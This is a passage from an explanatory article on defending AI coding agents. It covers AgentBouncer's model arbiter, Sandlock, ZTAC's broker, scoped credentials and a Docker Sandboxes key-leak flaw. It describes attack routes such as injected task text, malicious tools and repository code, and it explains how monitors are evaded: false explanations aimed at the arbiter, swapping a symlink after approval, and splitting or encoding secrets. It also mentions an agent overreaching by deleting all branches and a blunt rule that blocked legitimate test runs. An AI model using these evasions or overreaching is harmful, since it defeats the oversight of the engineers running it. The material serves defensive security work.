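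7. The kernel then either carries out the call or returns a permission error. After a refusal by the arbiter, AgentBouncer adds an explanation to the tool's output so that the agent can continue with its task.

In this case the arbiter refused the deletion, and the agent still fixed the bug it was working on.

The arbiter's instructions are to refuse anything unsafe, even if the task seems to need it, and to allow anything both safe and clearly necessary. For other actions, the less necessary an action looks, the more certain the arbiter must be that it is safe. A scratch file in `/tmp` is acceptable even if its purpose is unclear. A new line in `~/.bashrc` is acceptable if the user asked for a change to the shell's search path, but not if the task is to update a README file, so a fixed rule about `~/.bashrc` would get one of these cases wrong.

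AgentBouncer uses its own proxy to decrypt web requests and give the arbiter their full web addresses and contents. The arbiter can then distinguish a package download from an upload of the engineer's files, even when both involve a site that a hostname allowlist would permit.

The fixed rules and stored decisions make this practical. An average task required 28,167 decisions, and the arbiter made only 7.8 of them. If it had made them all, each task would have taken about 25.5 hours of its time and cost $13 in model fees.

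### 340 attacks by four routes

To test AgentBouncer, Joos and Pradel took 85 harmful goals based on an existing collection, such as stealing files, changing system settings or giving an outsider control of the machine. They paired each goal with a task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with hidden tests that check the agent's repair. Each goal reached the agent by four routes, for a total of 340 attacks:

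- text in the task description told the agent to run a harmful command;
- an extra tool did its advertised job and secretly did harm as well;
- the task description told the agent to run a malicious script already on the machine;
- code in the repository did harm when the agent ran the tests or loaded the project.

Without a defence, 99.41% of the attacks succeeded. AgentBouncer reduced this to 10.59%, or 36 attacks. In runs without an attack, the agent solved 72.94% of tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it.

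The small rise in solved tasks is probably chance. Another defence, LlamaGuard-Prompt, blocked nothing in the runs without an attack, so its agent was effectively unsupervised, yet that agent solved 75.29% of tasks. Differences of about four points can evidently occur between identical set-ups, so the test rules out a large loss of useful work but not a small one.

AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds and a negligible $0.0036 in model fees per task. The delay increased the running time by 79%, which hardly matters for an overnight job, but an engineer waiting at the terminal would notice it.

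The table compares AgentBouncer with the other defences. The last two columns are for runs without an attack.

| Defence | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved | Harmless tool calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.41% | 71.47% | – |
| AgentSpec | Each tool call, against fixed rules | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | The first prompt, with a model | 84.12% | 75.29% | – |
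| LlamaGuard-Tool | Each tool call, with a model | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
| Drift | Whether each tool call fits a plan, with a model | 83.53% | 67.06% | 1.04% |
| AgentSentinel | System events after they happen, with a model | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls before they happen, with rules and a model | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |

AgentSpec shows the weakness of fixed rules that match the text of a command. It stopped every attack that used a script already on the machine, but only because one of its rules blocked any command that ran Python. The same rule kept the agent from testing its own repairs. AgentSpec did little against malicious tools, and 89.41% of those attacks succeeded. Even the overall figure overstates its protection, because its rules contain patterns from the collection that supplied the attacks.

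AgentSentinel's results support checking actions before they run instead of afterward. AgentSentinel stops a program after detecting a harmful action, and in 24 attacks it stopped the program when the damage was already complete.

AgentBouncer also wrongly refused at least one system call in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of the calls failed as a result. Many of these refusals concerned `/etc/passwd`, which the `ls` command reads to show the names of file owners. When `ls` can't read that file, it prints ID numbers instead and continues.

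### What the remaining 36 attacks mean

The 10.59% success rate is an average over a particular list of attacks, not the chance that the next attack will succeed. The list has 340 attacks, 20 in each of 17 categories. All 36 successes came from six categories, where the success rate was 30%, so an attacker who knew this would concentrate on those six.

Most of the successful attacks were steps that look harmless on their own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Others succeeded because the arbiter lacked information. When a program tried to write to `~/.bashrc`, the arbiter had no access to the content being written, and 5 of the 20 attempts to put malicious code there succeeded.

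Attackers can also mislead the arbiter. Attacks that put text in the task description succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for the other two routes. The arbiter reads the task description, so a false explanation for a harmful command reaches it too. An attacker who knew about the arbiter could write text aimed at it.

For these reasons AgentBouncer is a poor choice as the only control. If a sandbox leaves out the SSH key, the agent can't read it, whatever the task description says, whereas the arbiter might allow the read in one task and refuse it in another. On the example server, the engineer should use the sandbox to block everything that no task needs, and could use an arbiter for decisions that depend on the task, such as whether to delete a directory in the project.

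Even there, stored decisions could weaken the protection. Permission to write in a directory includes permission to delete files in it. If the arbiter allowed one edit and extended the permission to the whole project, a later command could delete the project without another check. Stored decisions accounted for 2 of the 36 successful attacks.

In one experiment, Joos and Pradel removed the arbiter and refused everything that the 60 rules did not allow. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks. This seems to be weak evidence against fixed limits, because the rules did not let the agent change the repository, which any usable sandbox for a coding agent would allow. Davidovich and colleagues found a much smaller loss when the project stayed writable.

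The comparison also leaves out an ordinary operating-system sandbox with a writable project and a restricted network. It would have stopped some of the same attacks, including the deletion of `/etc/gshadow`, so the results don't show how much AgentBouncer would add for an engineer who already has such a sandbox.

### Commercial agents that let a model approve commands

Claude Code's auto mode, the default since August 2026, also has a model review actions before they run. Testers rarely refused a dangerous command after 50 prompts, possibly because they were fatigued. A model doesn't get fatigued, but it can make other mistakes, and what it can catch depends on the information it is given.

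LlamaGuard-Tool refused so many tool calls that the agent could barely work. Drift let the agent work but missed every attack that came through a malicious tool, a script on the machine or the repository's own code. These results show how hard it is to judge a program from the command that starts it, but they don't measure auto mode, which uses a different model and different instructions.

Reviewing commands is more useful when the harm is visible in the command. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up one branch of a remote repository, and the agent might propose deleting every branch. A sandbox that allows connections to that server would allow both actions, but a model reviewing the command can compare it with the request. Auto mode and a sandbox can therefore each stop actions that the other allows.

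### Sandlock: fixed rules in the kernel, other decisions outside it

Sandlock also makes some decisions while a program runs, but it uses operator-supplied code rather than a language model. The kernel enforces every rule that the operator can set in advance, such as which directories a command may read. A supervisor program outside the sandbox handles only questions that depend on what the command does, such as which web page it requests. *Sandlock* specifies that an action fails if neither can make a decision safely.

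Limits can therefore change partway through a job. Installing a package requires network access, but running the tests afterwards may not. The supervisor can detect that the test program is about to start and remove network access for the rest of the run. A malicious program can run under another name, so Sandlock's developers advise using such signals only to tighten limits, never as the security boundary itself.

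A supervisor also has to prevent a program from changing its request after the check. For a network connection, Sandlock's supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. Before it inspects the arguments of a new program, it freezes every process that could alter them.

Sandlock can also store a command's file changes separately until the operator applies or discards them. If the coding agent deleted the project's tests, the engineer could discard the deletion, and no model would have to detect the mistake beforehand. This doesn't work for network actions, because Sandlock can't take back a message or restore a database on another machine.

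Starting a command in Sandlock takes about 5 milliseconds longer than starting it normally. When the supervisor handles network traffic, each exchange of messages takes about 35 microseconds longer, which is trivial compared with a language model call.

There is little evidence that Sandlock's protection is strong. It passed all ten of its developers' checks, but these were simple tests of whether a rule allowed or blocked an action. The developers also assume that the kernel, the supervisor and the agent software are trustworthy. Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later and does not start if the kernel lacks a feature it needs, which is safer than Codex's "best effort" use of Landlock.

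### Checking the object instead of its name

Sandlock trusts the agent software, whereas *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) assumes that an attacker already controls it. Commey traces many recent attacks on coding agents to one mistake, approving a name without checking what it refers to. For example, a file called `cert.txt` may be a link to `.env`, where the project keeps its passwords. A rule that protects `.env` by name doesn't stop an agent from opening `cert.txt`. In one case disclosed in July 2026, six coding assistants wrote to a file in the user's home directory through such a link, while the approval dialog showed only the link's name.

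Commey's system, ZTAC, puts the agent in a sandbox where it can't open project files, use the network or start programs. It can only send requests to a broker, a separate program that acts for it. The broker:

1. verifies which agent sent the request;
2. works out which file, program or server the request refers to;
3. applies the policy to that object;
4. holds the request for a person if the policy requires approval;
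5. carries out the action, after checking that the object is still the same;
6. records the result.

In ZTAC, an approval covers a single use, expires after ten minutes and applies only to the object the person saw. An earlier version lacked the last restriction. An agent could get approval to read a harmless file through a link, point the link at `.env` and then use the approval to read the passwords. Commey found eight flaws while testing ZTAC, and seven were mismatches between a name and the object it referred to. Commey kept making this mistake even while looking for it, so other agents probably contain it too.

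The agent also needs approval to write files that other programs run later, such as hooks and editor tasks.

Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against ZTAC and three simpler configurations.

| Configuration | Succeeded | Held for approval | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool allowlist | 66 | 0 | 8 |
| Tool allowlist and a sandbox for commands | 56 | 0 | 18 |
| ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 58 |

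The third configuration imitates the sandboxes in commercial agents. It did badly partly because Commey's attacks target gaps that such sandboxes leave open, including readable files outside the project and agent software that runs without a sandbox. Its result isn't an estimate of how often a real attack on Claude Code or Codex would succeed.

The two attacks that defeated ZTAC sent a secret to an approved server, one in encoded form and the other in two pieces. ZTAC searches outgoing requests for recognisable keys, but it can't detect every disguised one. A person reviews the 14 held requests, and if that person approved them all, as many as 16 attacks might succeed.

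ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with 8 approval prompts, but only 4 of 7 longer jobs. Its main restriction is that it doesn't let one program start another, which stops many build tools from working. The `npm test` command on the example server would probably fail for this reason. Requests to the broker are fast, at about 4 milliseconds each. The tests also used only one small Python project on a Mac and no working agent, so a company would have to adapt ZTAC considerably before using it.

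### Narrow, short-lived credentials and separate accounts

A broker or sandbox can make a credential harder to steal, but it doesn't change what a thief can do with it. In April 2026, Daytona (2026), which provides sandboxes for running agents' code, disclosed a flaw that could expose its customers' credentials. A stolen credential had all the permissions of the account that launched the sandbox, and its use would have looked like ordinary activity in Daytona's logs.

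Suppose the example company wants its operations agent to check and restart a database in the cloud. The engineer's cloud token would work, but it may also be able to delete the database and its backups. The engineer could create separate accounts instead:

| Job | Account | Permission | Credential lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the database and read its logs | `ops-read` | Read status and logs, but not customer records | One hour, with automatic renewal |
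| Restart the database | `ops-restart` | Restart this database and nothing else | Ten minutes, for one request |
| Delete data or change backups | None for the agent | An engineer does this from a personal account | – |

Separate accounts for reading and making changes are useful because the agent reads far more often than it changes anything. If text in a log misleads the model while the agent is only investigating, the agent's credential can't restart or delete the database. Distinct account names also make it possible to tell from the provider's log whether the agent or the engineer made a change.

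A program outside the agent has to issue the restart credential, because otherwise the agent could give itself more access. That program could use an argument rule like Progent's to check that the request names the right database. It wouldn't need to wake the engineer, because a badly timed restart is a nuisance the company can recover from.

Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 software packages containing decoy keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). In the first round, automated scanners tried half of the AWS keys within 51 seconds and all of them within 15 minutes, so a credential that lasts an hour would still have been valid when the scanners tried it.

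Other thieves tested the OpenAI keys early on, then barely used them for weeks. About a month after the last package appeared, someone used one key to spend the account's whole balance in less than a day, long after a short-lived credential would have expired. The researchers suspect that thieves test keys and hold them for resale.

Some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the second round had restricted permissions, and nobody used any of them to run a model. The scanners apparently recognised that these keys were less valuable. This is encouraging evidence for limiting what a credential can do, but it concerns thieves looking for free computing. Someone who wants to disrupt the example company might be satisfied with a credential that can only restart its database.

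### Keeping the secret outside the sandbox

An agent can use a credential without holding it. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how this works in Docker Sandboxes, a microVM product for coding agents. The sandbox contains a placeholder instead of the real key. When the agent sends a request to a service such as Anthropic, a proxy on the host intercepts it, inserts the real key and forwards it. A malicious package that searches the sandbox's files and environment variables finds only the placeholder.

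LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* describes a similar arrangement for the company's hosted sandboxes. Vercel, another hosting company, adds a credential only to requests that go to a matching domain, and overwrites any credential that code in the sandbox supplied in the same header. That can keep a malicious script from uploading files to the attacker's own account on an approved site, because the script can't log in to that account.

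These proxies make credentials harder to copy, but a malicious script in the sandbox can still misuse them. If the proxy adds a GitHub token that can delete repositories, the script can send a deletion request and the proxy will attach the token. The token therefore still needs narrow permissions. The engineer could also have the proxy block some requests, such as deletions, if it supports such rules.

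The engineer also has to check which sandboxes can use each credential. According to Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools*, a stored service credential is available to all future sandboxes by default. If the engineer ran both agents in Docker Sandboxes, the coding agent could use a credential meant for the operations agent. Docker lets the engineer limit a credential to one named sandbox, which would be better here.

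### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

A proxy that adds secrets is only safe if it sends each secret to the right place. On 30 November 2026 Docker fixed a flaw that could make its proxy send real keys to an attacker. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs discovered the flaw. According to PCQuest, it affected versions from 0.43.0 up to but not including 0.55.0.

Third-party kits are packages that set up an agent for use in a sandbox. Some need the user's approval before the proxy will add credentials to their requests. Docker says this approval covers both the service and the domain. For example, a user might allow a kit to use an Anthropic key with Anthropic's own domain.

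Docker recorded the approved domain, but on later runs it checked only that the user had approved the service, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, which summarizes reporting by BleepingComputer. If an update to the kit changed the destination, the proxy could send the key to a server the user had never approved, without asking again. The same faulty code handled credentials for 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub.

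The proxy on the host sent the key out, so the malicious kit never had to escape from the microVM or read the key inside it. The microVM did not fail. Docker relied on an earlier approval after the facts behind it had changed, which is the kind of mistake that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation guards against.

The logs recorded that the proxy had allowed a connection but not that it had added a key, so, according to IT之家, an administrator would have seen only an ordinary entry. Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a test credential, and the published findings don't confirm any widespread theft.

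Version 0.55.0 enforces the approved destinations for both API keys and account logins. If an approval doesn't list a destination, Docker now treats the approval as missing, which is a fail-safe default. PCQuest recommends updating, reviewing the permissions of third-party kits, replacing any key that may have leaked, and checking bills and repository activity for unexpected use.

The example company could also add this case to its regular sandbox tests. The engineer would approve a dummy credential for one test server, change the destination to a second server that the company controls, and check that the credential never arrives there.
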